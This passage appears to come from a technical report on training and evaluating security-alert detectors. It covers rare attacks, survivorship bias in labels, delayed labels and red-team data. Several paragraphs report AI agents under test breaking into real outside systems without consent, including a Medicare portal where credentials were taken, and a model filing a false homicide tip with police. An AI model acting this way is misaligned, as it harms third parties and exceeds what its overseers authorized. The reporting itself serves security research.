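Even the 0.01% share exaggerates how common known attacks were, because the 1,114 alerts came from just three attacks. A single break-in through a badly configured database produced 1,101 of them, and the other two attacks account for 13 alerts out of 14.4 million. The true share is uncertain because the unknown group could contain attacks that the SOC missed. By comparison, Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, which would give more than 1,100 over the same period, though he was counting attempts.

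The third row measures the semantic gap: the rule correctly caught what it was written to catch, but the activity was legitimate. Outside testers whom the center had invited to probe its defenses set off 2.7 million alerts. Websites that the center hosted for partner organizations caused another 1.4 million, because their foreign names looked like a sign of compromise. Yang and colleagues needed two of the SOC's analysts to go through the alert types one by one, and some harmless sources were in nobody's records. The apparent attacker active on the most days, 573, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up.

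Failed attack attempts are hard to label because they are malicious, but an analyst can usually ignore them. Labeling them harmless teaches a model to overlook attack patterns, while labeling them malicious teaches it to raise unnecessary alarms. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping them separate from successful attacks and testing detectors on data with about 0.01% positives. By contrast, GPT-5's 98% triage accuracy in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) was measured on a set in which half the alerts were attacks.

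These figures come from one research center with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues say they don't expect them to hold for every SOC. They also had only network alerts, not those from individual computers. The Hacker News article has newer figures, but it is a security vendor's account of its own customers' data, and the vendor has an interest in making alert volumes look unmanageable. It covers 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 of which came from employees' use of AI tools. The vendor classified 94.1% of those 73,000 as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks such as an agent running with its safeguards switched off, and 0.02%, or around 15 alerts, as real attacks. The 0.02% is close to the Illinois share, but the two studies define their categories differently, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

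### Grouping events into incidents

The base rate depends on what one counts. Erbacher's most pessimistic calculation counts network packets, the small units into which computers split their traffic. At 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, a tool that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst clears 12 an hour, the organization would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. That staffing is unrealistic, and Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is smaller when counting whole connections.

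A natural reply to Axelsson is therefore to judge larger units, such as a computer over a day or an entire incident. Axelsson did this on a small scale, treating 10 records as one event because that was the size of an average intrusion in his data. This reduces the number of false alarms a day but leaves the base rate unchanged, since 2 in 100,000 is the same as 20 in 1,000,000. Grouping raises the base rate only when it reduces the number of harmless units by a larger factor than the number of malicious ones.

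Suppose Calder suffers one intrusion a year like the one in March, which left traces on four computers and in about seven computer-days. Assume a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate at every level.

| Unit | Units a year | Malicious | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One computer for one day | 365,000 | 7 | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| One computer for one month | 12,000 | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |
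| The whole company for one month | 12 | 1 | 8% | 90% |

The gain is large, but an alarm in the last row means only that somebody was in the network at some point in March. It gives an analyst nowhere to start and arrives after the contracts have been stolen.

The table's assumption is also hard to meet. If each computer records 1,000 events a day and one suspicious event is enough to flag the computer, holding false alarms to 1% of computer-days requires a false positive rate of about 0.001% per event, which is Axelsson's requirement again. Grouping records avoids this requirement only if the detector can judge them together. For example, each step at Calder had a harmless explanation, but a foreign login, an old script and a backup account on a clerk's workstation are harder to explain as a set.

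Combining evidence does work in some places. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the combined weak alerts of a company with more than 50,000 employees and reported that it found all 592 attacks with 2 false positives. The Illinois center recorded only 227 successful break-ins in twenty years, so "attack" probably means something broader in the Roelofs study. Canale's comparison isolates the effect better because it uses the same signals with and without links between related accounts, machines and services. With at most ten false alarms a day, linking raised recall from 62% to 81% on attacks that crossed several systems, but only from 63% to 66% on attacks confined to one.

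But with the links, analysts had to open 4.3 case files per detected attack instead of 2.2, because suspicion spread to everything the attacker had touched. The method relied on accurate records of who owns which device, and without them false alarms rose by 64%. For attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, recall fell from 97% to 30%. The simulation produced about 49 attacks a day for 200 people. At a realistic base rate, Canale expects false case files to fill the analysts' day unless software merges them further.

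Yang and colleagues found some support for grouping alerts in the Illinois data. All three attacks in the later period stood out by the rare combinations of alerts on the affected computer, although three attacks are very little to base a method on. Grouping had also lost data there, because the monitoring software had been merging each attacker's scans into one alert to reduce volume, which discarded the addresses of the scanned machines. Yang and colleagues had to recover them from connection logs that the center deletes after two years. Grouping could not help with four of the eleven attacks between 2018 and 2022, because they had raised no relevant network alert.

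Grouping alerts into incidents also gives a learner fewer positive examples. The 1,101 alerts from the database break-in become one incident, and the center's 578 days of alerts then contain three incidents.

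## Learning only from the intrusions that were caught

The Illinois center's three incidents are the ones that somebody found. An intrusion is recorded as an attack only if a detector, an analyst or an outsider discovers it. Otherwise, any traces it leaves remain among the harmless records. A detector trained on past attacks therefore learns only from those that were discovered. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the cases that passed through a filter, in this case discovery, as if they were all the cases.

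This is a selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. The usual example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether that person committed another crime. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Closing the day 17 alert at Calder had the same effect. A SOC is worse off than a court in one respect, because the court knows it has no outcome for the people it detained, while Calder recorded the missed theft as harmless.

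Learning to detect network attacks takes reliable labels that developers typically don't have. Arp, Quiring and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for common mistakes. In a later version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), they report that 60% of the papers had sampling bias, meaning the data didn't represent the real mix of cases.

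### A record of 74 intrusions out of 100

Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 intrusions in a year. Eighty are noisy, meaning they use well-known tools and set off alerts. Twenty are quiet, like the one at Calder. The detection propensity, which is the probability that an attack of a given kind is discovered and so receives a label, is 90% for noisy intrusions and 10% for quiet ones. The companies' record therefore holds 72 noisy intrusions and 2 quiet ones. Quiet intrusions make up 20% of all intrusions but less than 3% of the record.

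A developer now tests two new detectors on the 74 recorded intrusions.

| | Catches of noisy | Catches of quiet | Recall on the record | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 5% | 93% | 77% |
| Detector B | 85% | 60% | 84% | 80% |

Among the 74 recorded intrusions, A catches on average 68.4 of the 72 noisy ones and 0.1 of the 2 quiet ones, a recall of 93%. Among all 100 intrusions, it catches 76 noisy ones and 1 quiet one, a recall of 77%. The record therefore overstates A's recall by 16 points. It would also lead the developer to choose A, even though B is better overall and finds 12 quiet intrusions to A's one.

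The size of the error follows a simple rule. Let e be the detection propensity of an intrusion under the existing defenses, and r the probability that the new detector catches it. Taking averages over all the intrusions that happened:

recall on the record − true recall = Cov(e, r) / mean(e)

Cov(e, r) is the covariance, which is positive when the new detector tends to do well on the same intrusions as the old defenses. For detector A it is 0.115, and dividing by the mean propensity of 0.74 gives the 16 points. A detector that did equally well on quiet and noisy intrusions would get an accurate score from this record, even though the record is badly unbalanced. A detector that did better on quiet intrusions would get a score that was too low.

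The calculation assumes that, within each kind of intrusion, the ones the old defenses caught are no easier for the new detector to catch than the ones they missed. That is optimistic, because the two quiet intrusions in the record were probably discovered through some mistake by the intruder that would also help a new detector.

### Training each detector on the last one's catches

Suppose the companies replace their old defenses with detector A, and the next year brings another 100 intrusions with the same mix. A finds 76 noisy ones and 1 quiet one, and these 77 become the training data for a third detector. With a single quiet example to learn from, the third detector might catch 95% of noisy intrusions but only 2% of quiet ones. Its recall on the record it trained on is 93.8%, up from A's 92.6%, while its true recall is 76.4%, down from A's 77%. The measured score improves as the quiet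 intrusions disappear from view. (The drop from 5% to 2% is an invented figure. The loop needs only some tendency for detectors to do worse on what they have rarely seen.)

The loop weakens if the record also includes intrusions found in other ways, such as through a hunt, a call from the police or a ransom note. Keeping the old defenses running beside the new detector also helps, if they don't all miss the same intrusions.

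In practice, the missed intrusions stay in the data labeled as harmless activity, rather than being absent as assumed so far. In the first year's record, these are 8 noisy intrusions and 18 quiet ones. A perfect detector would raise an alarm on all 100 intrusions, and the developer would count 26 of those alarms as false positives, for a precision of 74%. The old defenses would score 100% on both precision and recall because they produced the labels, so a new detector would score best on this record by imitating them.

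With this bias, reinforcement learning can produce an agent that does worse than the old defenses. Under Canale's triage reward, for example, closing an alert earns more than reviewing it when the chance of an attack is below 0.4. If the old defenses caught one in ten quiet intrusions and the agent can't tell one from another, each has a 0.1 chance of being an attack according to the labels. Closing then earns 0.8 on average and review earns 0.05. With correct labels, closing would earn −1 and review 0.5. The agent learns to close every quiet intrusion, including the one in ten that the old defenses would have caught. Harmless events that resemble quiet intrusions would lower the probability further.

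Arp and colleagues warn against removing doubtful records from test data. Only the clear cases remain, which raises the detector's score without improving the detector.

### Weighting by the chance of being caught

A developer who knows the propensities can correct the record by counting each caught intrusion as 1/e intrusions, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. The 72 noisy intrusions then count as 72/0.9 = 80 and the 2 quiet ones as 2/0.1 = 20, which restores the true mix. Weighting A's catches the same way gives 68.4/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 77 out of 100, its true recall. The developer can apply the same weights to training examples or rewards.

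It assumes the propensities are right. Each propensity is the number of caught intrusions divided by the total, and the total is unknown. With the same 74 recorded intrusions, a developer who believed the propensity of quiet intrusions was 5% would infer 40 of them and put A's recall at 65%, while one who believed it was 20% would infer 10 and get 85%. Staged attacks can supply an estimate, but only for the kinds of attack somebody thinks to stage. The propensity also changes when attackers change their methods or a company buys a new product.

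The method also assumes that the caught quiet intrusions resemble the missed ones, since each caught one represents nine missed ones as well as itself. Its estimate varies widely when catches are few. Even with the right propensity, there is a 12% chance that the companies catch none of the 20 quiet intrusions in a given year, and the estimate is then zero. If they catch three, the estimate is 30.

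The method fails when the propensity is zero. Suppose there were also 30 intrusions of a third kind, which the existing defenses never catch. The record still holds 72 noisy intrusions and 2 quiet ones, so the weighted total is still 100 when the true total is 130. If detector A can't catch the third kind either, its true recall is 59%, but the weighted estimate is still 77%. Intrusions of the third kind would need a weight of 1/0, but the record has none to apply it to, and the developer can't tell from the record that the third kind exists.

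Whether a propensity is zero depends on which sources the record uses. A record built only from the Illinois center's network alerts would have missed the four attacks that raised no relevant alert, though the SOC knew about them from other sources.

### Estimating the missed intrusions from an overlap

Biologists have a way of counting fish in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Two detectors watching the same network allow the same calculation, known as capture-recapture. If the first finds n₁ intrusions, the second finds n₂, and m of them appear on both lists, the estimated total is

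N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose detector A runs alongside the old defenses on the 80 noisy intrusions. The old defenses find 72 and A finds 76. If they work independently, about 68.4 intrusions appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 72 × 76 / 68.4 = 80. We don't need to know the old defenses' propensity beforehand, because we can estimate it from the share of A's catches that they also found, 68.4 / 76 = 90%.

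The estimate is less accurate for all 100 intrusions together. The old defenses find 74, A finds 77, and the overlap is 68.5, so the estimate is 83 instead of 100. The two detectors are still independent within each kind, but both do well on noisy intrusions and badly on quiet ones. That makes the overlap for the whole group larger than chance would produce, so coverage looks better than it is.

Applying the formula to each kind of intrusion separately would fix this in principle, but the expected overlap for quiet intrusions is 0.1. In most years the overlap would be zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

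Detectors trained on the same record make the problem worse. If A copied the old defenses exactly, both lists would hold the same 74 intrusions and the estimate would be 74 × 74 / 74 = 74, which implies that nothing was missed. Sources that observe different things, such as endpoint logs and tips from outside the company, work better together. But if each tends to miss what the other finds, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

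The method also requires both sources to cover the same network and period, and analysts to recognize when two alarms belong to one intrusion. Analysts must first remove false alarms from both lists, because a false alarm left on one list counts as an intrusion that the other source missed. As with weighting, the total leaves out intrusions that neither source can detect.

### Checking records that raised no alarm

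The third correction is to pick unflagged records at random and investigate them as though each had triggered an alarm. Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand, either for a random sample or for the apparent false positives. The random sample has a large statistical advantage because the investigator chooses each record's probability of selection, so the weights are exact and no record has a probability of zero.

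The drawback is that malicious computer-days are rare. The March intrusion touched only about 7 of Calder's 365,000 computer-days in a year. If Calder's analysts audited 1,000 computer-days at random, they would have a 98% chance of finding nothing. Even then, at the usual 95% confidence level, there could be as many as 1,100 malicious computer-days in the year. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven, the analysts would have to audit about 127,000 computer-days. At half an hour each, that would occupy more than 30 people for a year, and Calder's SOC has five.

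Sampling at random, but at unequal rates, reduces the work this takes. Calder could audit one in every 20 closed alerts and a much smaller fraction of everything else, then weight each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection. The day 17 alert would have had a 5% chance of a second look, compared with about 0.3% for a computer-day in the 1,000-day audit. An agent in training can produce the same kind of sample if it randomly picks a small, fixed fraction of the alerts it would have closed and sends them for full investigation.

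Investigating apparent false positives takes even less work. If the developer in the earlier example investigated the detector B alarms that the record counts as false, they would find about 11 quiet intrusions. But this method can't reveal a kind of attack that every detector misses.

All of these checks depend on the auditor recognizing an intrusion. An auditor who accepted the harmless explanation for the backup account's login on day 10 would add a second wrong label, which would carry more weight because it came from an audit. An audit therefore has to go beyond the logs, for example by asking the administrator.

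### Intrusions that the victims missed

Direct evidence of missed intrusions has to come from someone other than the victim. A red team can supply it because it knows what it did. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red team tests and publishes some of the results. In one test, a red team stayed in the network of a large infrastructure organization with a mature security program and moved between the organization's sites. The organization detected none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response (CISA, 2023).

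In another CISA test, which began in 2023 at a federal agency that had received no warning, the red team went undetected for five months, until CISA told the agency. CISA then helped the agency separate the red team's traces from other unexpected events, some of which could have come from a real adversary.

An intrusion can also be partly detected. In the test described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the organization found evidence of the testers' initial activity but failed to act on it promptly, according to a CISA finding quoted by the news site MeriTalk.

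The most informative comparison comes from two tests that CISA ran at the same time and published in August 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), the two organizations responded very differently to nearly identical methods. The water utility's SOC detected and isolated the first intrusion and contained some of the later activity. The other organization, in the government sector, learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards, as Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. The red team eventually took full control of both networks.

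Accounts of the weaker SOC differ. Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) describes the red team as undetected, while eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the SOC received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Both can be true if the software raised alerts and nobody recognized them as signs of an intrusion. Those alerts would then enter the training data labeled as harmless.

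The pair also shows that detection propensity can depend on the organization, not just the kind of attack. Nearly the same attack had a high chance of discovery at one organization and a low one at the other, so a developer who pools records from many companies gets most of the examples from those with the best defenses.

CISA's cases cannot provide a national detection rate, because organizations request most of these tests and the agency chooses which to publish. A test that a SOC stopped on the first morning may make a less instructive advisory than one in which the team moved through the network for months.

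Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models the AI developer was testing on simulated targets broke into the real systems of three outside organizations, which had not agreed to any test. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a follow-up on September 9.

| 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| January | The fourth incident takes place. Anthropic doesn't notice. |
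| April | The earliest of the other three takes place. Anthropic doesn't notice. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic reviews its test transcripts and finds three incidents. |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies the affected organizations but can't reach one of them. |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its report on the three. |
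| August | Anthropic finds the January incident. |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident, having notified everyone affected. |

In its July report, Anthropic writes that the two affected organizations it had reached had neither detected the activity nor contacted Anthropic. A later passage extends this claim to all three affected organizations, but Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, so the evidence for that one is weaker. One of the three was a security company, though the report doesn't specify whether it was one of the two reached. Anthropic doesn't name the organizations, so outsiders have only its account of what they noticed. In one incident, a public software registry's security systems removed the malicious file the model had uploaded after about an hour, but the break-in behind it came to light only through Anthropic's review.

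Anthropic's own search also missed an incident. The July review covered 141,006 test runs but not a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, so the January incident had a detection propensity of zero. Anthropic came across it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

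The earlier search and the wider second search found the same four incidents, so a capture-recapture estimate puts the total at four. The wider search is evidence that few serious incidents remain undiscovered, but the estimate is less reliable than the arithmetic makes it look, because the people who designed the second search already knew about the four incidents and both searches relied on AI agents that may overlook the same things.

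More incidents, most of them less serious, have since emerged from the same transcript reviews. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* covers a later report on federal, state and local sites, and on a false homicide tip that a Claude model submitted to the Philadelphia police. The department had marked the tip, dated July 18, as spam, and it confirmed that Anthropic had recently told it about the submission.

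## Labels that arrive months late

Some missed intrusions are eventually discovered, often weeks or months after the intruder got in. A late label's usefulness depends on how the intrusion was discovered and which logs still exist.

### How old intrusions come to light

Sometimes a police force or a security company finds stolen files, or traffic leading back to Calder, before Calder notices anything, and tells the company. The notice usually includes a date, an address or a file, which is enough to label one event and start an investigation. The notice is unconfirmed until someone at Calder checks it, because inboxes for such notices also receive hoaxes.

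Retrospective hunting means searching old logs for signs that nobody knew to look for at the time. Suppose that on day 40 another victim of Calder's intruder publishes the internet address the intruder signed in from. Calder can then search its stored login log for that address and, three weeks before the analyst's hunt, label the day 3 login malicious. The search would label nothing else, because the later logins came from the clerk's own workstation and the stolen contracts went to a storage service that Calder's IT team also uses. A match can also be wrong, since hosting companies reassign addresses between customers.

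A search that matches nothing is weak evidence of safety. In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher, who heads consulting at the incident-response company Mandiant, writes that attackers now change their infrastructure rapidly and use custom malware that runs only in memory. Kutscher (2026) concludes that fixed indicators such as addresses are no longer sufficient on their own.

Forensic work after damage, such as a ransom demand, gives the fullest labels. Investigators copy disks, collect logs and reconstruct the intruder's steps, so they can label a whole sequence of records, but only if those records still exist. Intruders sometimes clear logs, and companies delete old ones to save storage. If Calder keeps 90 days of logs, the foreign sign-in disappears on day 94, the backup account's login on day 101 and the upload on day 108. An investigator who started on day 100 could label the theft but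 not the sign-in that let the intruder in.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average before discovery. Investigators with 90 days of logs would have records of less than a quarter of such an intrusion, and none of its beginning. If a developer had already copied early records into a training set, they would still be labeled harmless, and no logs from that period would remain to help correct them.

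### Dwell time

Mandiant's report gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside body in 34%, and heard from the attacker in 14%. A summary reposted on longform.social gives the report's median as 9 days for intrusions that organizations found themselves and 25 days for those they learned about from outside.

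Attackers announced the intrusion in 44% of ransomware cases, because extortion requires the victim to know about it. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, so the first labels to reach a training set tend to describe extortion. Labels for espionage arrive months later, when more of the logs are gone.

These figures count only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. Better detection can make the median worse. Suppose a company has found five intrusions, after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 60 days, for a median of 14. If a new hunt uncovers two more that each went unnoticed for a year, the median rises to 30, although the company now knows more about its attackers. Mandiant attributes the rise in its own median largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, but it can't tell from its figures whether such intrusions became more common or defenders found more of them.

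### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running an experimental internal model, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending on medicines. The timeline below comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government released on November 23.

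| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
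| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| September 24 | The government makes it public | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the access to June 18, which would match the same early-morning event if the date is in universal time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to August 11.

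OpenAI, not the victim's own monitoring, produced this label. It found the activity while reviewing billions of old runs after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If the agency had kept logs for only 90 days, it would have lost its records of June 19 on September 17. Its staff were still checking logs against OpenAI's account on September 18.

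The label also changed after it arrived. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later OpenAI published a fuller statement, which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A developer who copied the first description into a training set would have labeled the intrusion correctly but left out the credential access.

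Most intruders don't notify their victims. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, however, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports.

### How many of last month's attacks are still marked harmless

Suppose defenders find half of all intrusions within a month and half of the remainder in each later month. Intrusions occur at an even rate of 100 a month, and a developer collects training data on June 30.

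| Month of intrusion | Marked as attacks on June 30 | Still marked harmless |
|---|---|---|
| March | 91 | 9 |
| April | 82 | 18 |
| May | 64 | 36 |
| June | 28 | 72 |

Of June's intrusions, 72% are still wrongly marked harmless. The share is half for those from the very start of the month and higher for those from the last week, which have had little time to be discovered. Over all four months, 34% of intrusions have the wrong label.

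Tested against these labels, even a perfect detector would have a precision of only 28% on June's intrusions, because its alarms on undiscovered intrusions again count as false. Judged by these labels, attacks also fell by more than two thirds between March and June, although the true number stayed the same. If attackers took up a new technique in June, most examples of it would train the model to treat it as harmless.

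Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, has a standard way to handle cases where the event hasn't happened yet. If a patient is still alive when a medical trial ends, researchers record that she lived at least that long, rather than dropping her from the data or assuming she will never die. Statisticians call such a case censored. An unlabeled record can be handled the same way, as one in which no intrusion has been discovered yet.

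Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that a record belongs to an attack, and F(t) the share of attacks that defenders find within time t. A record of age t has an attack label only if it belongs to an attack and someone has already found that attack, which has probability p × F(t). The probability that it has no label is therefore

1 − p × F(t)

Ordinary training treats every unlabeled record as harmless and penalizes the model by −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's estimated probability that the record is an attack. Training that allows for censoring uses −ln(1 − p × F(t)) instead, where F(t) is the probability that an attack would have been discovered by time t. If p is 0.9, the ordinary penalty is 2.30 from the start. The censored penalty is zero on the first day, 0.60 after a month and 1.12 after two, and it approaches 2.30 as F(t) approaches 1.

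The method needs F, which a developer has to estimate from intrusions that somebody found. Recent intrusions that take a long time to discover are missing from that record, so a naive estimate makes discovery look faster than it is. Using only intrusions from a year or more ago reduces the error but reflects older defenses. F also has to differ by kind of attack. If the undiscovered share kept halving at the rate implied by Mandiant's medians, defenders would find 77% of ordinary intrusions within 30 days (14-day median) but only 16% of espionage cases (122-day median). A single curve for all attacks would push the model to treat month-old records with no known intrusion as nearly settled. A curve built from discoveries also leaves out the intrusions that nobody ever finds.

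### Rewarding a decision made weeks ago

Calder's analyst closed the upload alert on day 18, and a colleague learned the truth on day 61. If an agent had closed it, the reward for that decision would have come 43 days later. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each step in between. For an agent that handles 50 alerts a day with a discount of 0.99 per alert, the correction would shrink to less than a billionth of its size, so the developer has to attach the reward to that particular case.

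By the time a label arrives, further training has changed the model. An algorithm can compensate by weighting the old attempt by how much more or less likely the current model is to take the same actions than the old model was. These weights become unstable over a long investigation. If the current model is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 actions, the attempt's weight is 1.2^20, or about 38.

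It is usually better to turn the old case into a new task, now that the correct answer is known, and let the current model attempt it. This works only if Calder saved all the data the agent could have looked at, not just what it did look at, since a new attempt may search a different log. Calder would have to save that data for every closed alert, before knowing which ones mattered.

A label that arrives late may also be out of date. Mandiant found that email phishing, the method used at Calder, started 14% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024 and only 6% in 2025, while phishing by telephone rose to 11%. A model trained on well-settled labels from 2024 would get too many examples of email phishing and too few of telephone phishing. Attackers also change their malware in response to detectors. *Trident* (2026) describes malware developers who submit early versions to VirusTotal, a public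 service that runs a file through many antivirus programs, and rework them until nothing flags them. It gives this as a reason why classifiers trained at a fixed point decay. Researchers call such change concept drift.

The defender's network changes too. In March, a large upload to the cloud was routine at Calder because the IT team was moving files. Once the move is over, the same upload deserves attention, so what was learned from March's activity may be wrong in May.

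### Waiting for good labels or training on bad ones

A developer can wait for the labels to settle or train on fresh ones that are partly wrong. If the median delay is 14 days and the share of labels still missing keeps halving at that rate, 90% arrive within 47 days. With a median of 122 days, that takes 405 days, so a developer who waited would be training on espionage from more than a year earlier.

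Most studies of this trade-off use malware files, which are an easier case than intrusions because a researcher can keep a file and scan it again years later. *Machine Learning (In) Security*, a 2020 preprint, gave the delay before malware labels become usable as ten days to more than two years. It also tested drift detectors, programs that monitor a model's performance and prompt retraining when it drops. It found that they improved detection considerably when labels came at once but reduced it when labels came late, because by the time a detector noticed a change, the model was learning outdated patterns. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) points to the cause. Most such detectors monitor whether predictions were correct, and researchers had tested well-known ones on the assumption that labels arrive almost immediately.

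A fair test has to train the model only on records from before a cutoff date, with only the labels that existed on that date, and then evaluate it on later records whose labels have had time to settle. Many studies split the records by date correctly but still train the model on labels assigned after the cutoff.

Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2024), in *ActDroid*, measured how that second mistake affects accuracy. They fed a set of models 62,000 malicious and 62,000 harmless Android apps, released between the end of 2018 and April 2021, in date order. Each model classified an app before training on it. In one version of the experiment the label was available immediately, and in the other it arrived with the app's VirusTotal report, on average 40 days after release. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for three kinds of evidence about an app.

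| Evidence used | Immediate labels | Delayed labels | Delayed labels, selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the app's code can make to Android (API calls) | 97.1% | 78.3% | 96.0% |
| Permissions the app asks for | 92.8% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Permissions and the requests seen while it runs | 94.7% | 90.8% | 95.4% |

The delay changed the ranking as well as the scores. API calls were the best evidence with immediate labels and nearly the worst with late ones, so a developer who tested without the delay would have picked the wrong design. Muzaffar and colleagues suggest that API calls change quickly, as attackers adapt and Android changes, while permissions describe an app's broad purpose and change less.

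Selective training recovered most of the loss. The model learned only from apps about which it was less than 80% confident, and retrained from scratch on recent data when a drift detector fired. This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that drift detectors do harm when labels arrive late. Muzaffar and colleagues think that which examples are selected matters as well as the retraining, which may explain the difference, but they didn't test the two parts separately. Their results also come from a dataset in which half the apps were malicious. They had no release dates for the malware, so they assumed each sample had appeared exactly 40 days before its report. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) lists reliable timestamps as a basic requirement for this kind of research.

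Later papers differ on whether to wait for reliable labels. *SEED* (2026) deals with models that store old examples and train on them repeatedly, so that one wrong label does repeated damage. It holds new samples out of the store for 1, 3 or 11 months while their labels settle. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes training without the wait, using pseudo-labels, which are the model's own verdicts treated as true. This risks a faster form of the loop described in the previous section. Muzaffar and colleagues cite a finding that DroidEvolver, an earlier Android detector that updated itself on its own verdicts, could poison itself.

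*When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests 15 classifiers on six synthetic and six real data streams, including KDDCup, an old collection of simulated network attacks, and a set of credit card frauds. On the synthetic streams, Awad and Sengar set the ratio Δ / W to 0.25, 1 and 2, where Δ is the number of steps labels take to arrive and W is the number of steps the drift from old to new behavior takes.

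They tested two remedies. Oversampling adds artificial examples of the rare class, but when labels are delayed, those examples are modeled on old attacks. Re-evaluation uses the updated model to rejudge cases still awaiting a label. It recovered the loss from delay on streams that drifted but had no effect on stable ones. On real data, adding oversampling to re-evaluation gave a detectable benefit in only one setting, and the methods that offered the best value on synthetic streams were not reliably the best on real ones.

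Re-evaluation is close to a retrospective hunt run by a model, so this result mildly supports rescoring Calder's closed alerts each time its detector improves. But the test conditions were easier than Calder's. Even the most imbalanced synthetic streams had one positive in ten, compared with about one in 10,000 alerts at the Illinois center. Every label in a given run also arrived after the same delay, whereas at a real company the labels for quiet attacks arrive last.

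## Red teams and adversary emulation as sources of labels

Calder learned on day 61 what its intruder already knew on day 3. A company can have that knowledge on the day of an attack if someone it trusts carries out the attack and records each step. Red teams do this, and the work is called adversary emulation when they deliberately copy a known attacker's techniques. Their records include the steps that no detector or analyst noticed, so these labels don't depend on detection propensity.

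One of the two tests that CISA published in August 2026 shows how a red team's record can correct a wrong label. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that red-team activity on a server that manages other machines set off an alert, which the defenders dismissed as a false positive because they couldn't identify the server's owner. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the endpoint software had rated the alerts about the team as low or medium severity, while false alarms, some of them rated high, overwhelmed the analysts. The team also read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed, so CISA knew both what had happened and what the defenders believed.

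### From single techniques to whole campaigns

Emulators describe their work with MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of what real attackers do. A tactic is a goal, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of reaching it. *MITRE ATT&CKとは* (三村, 2026) lists 15 tactics in the current version, 19.2. The foreign login at Calder on day 3 is an example of "valid accounts," and the password in the old script falls under "unsecured credentials." Someone still has to turn the named techniques into commands.

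| Source of the attack | What it runs | What connects the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Red Team | One small test of one technique | Nothing |
| Micro emulation | A short sequence of techniques that attackers often combine | A script |
| Caldera | A chain of techniques that software selects | Passwords and machines found in earlier steps |
| Published emulation plan | A known group's campaign, from entry to goal | A written order of steps |
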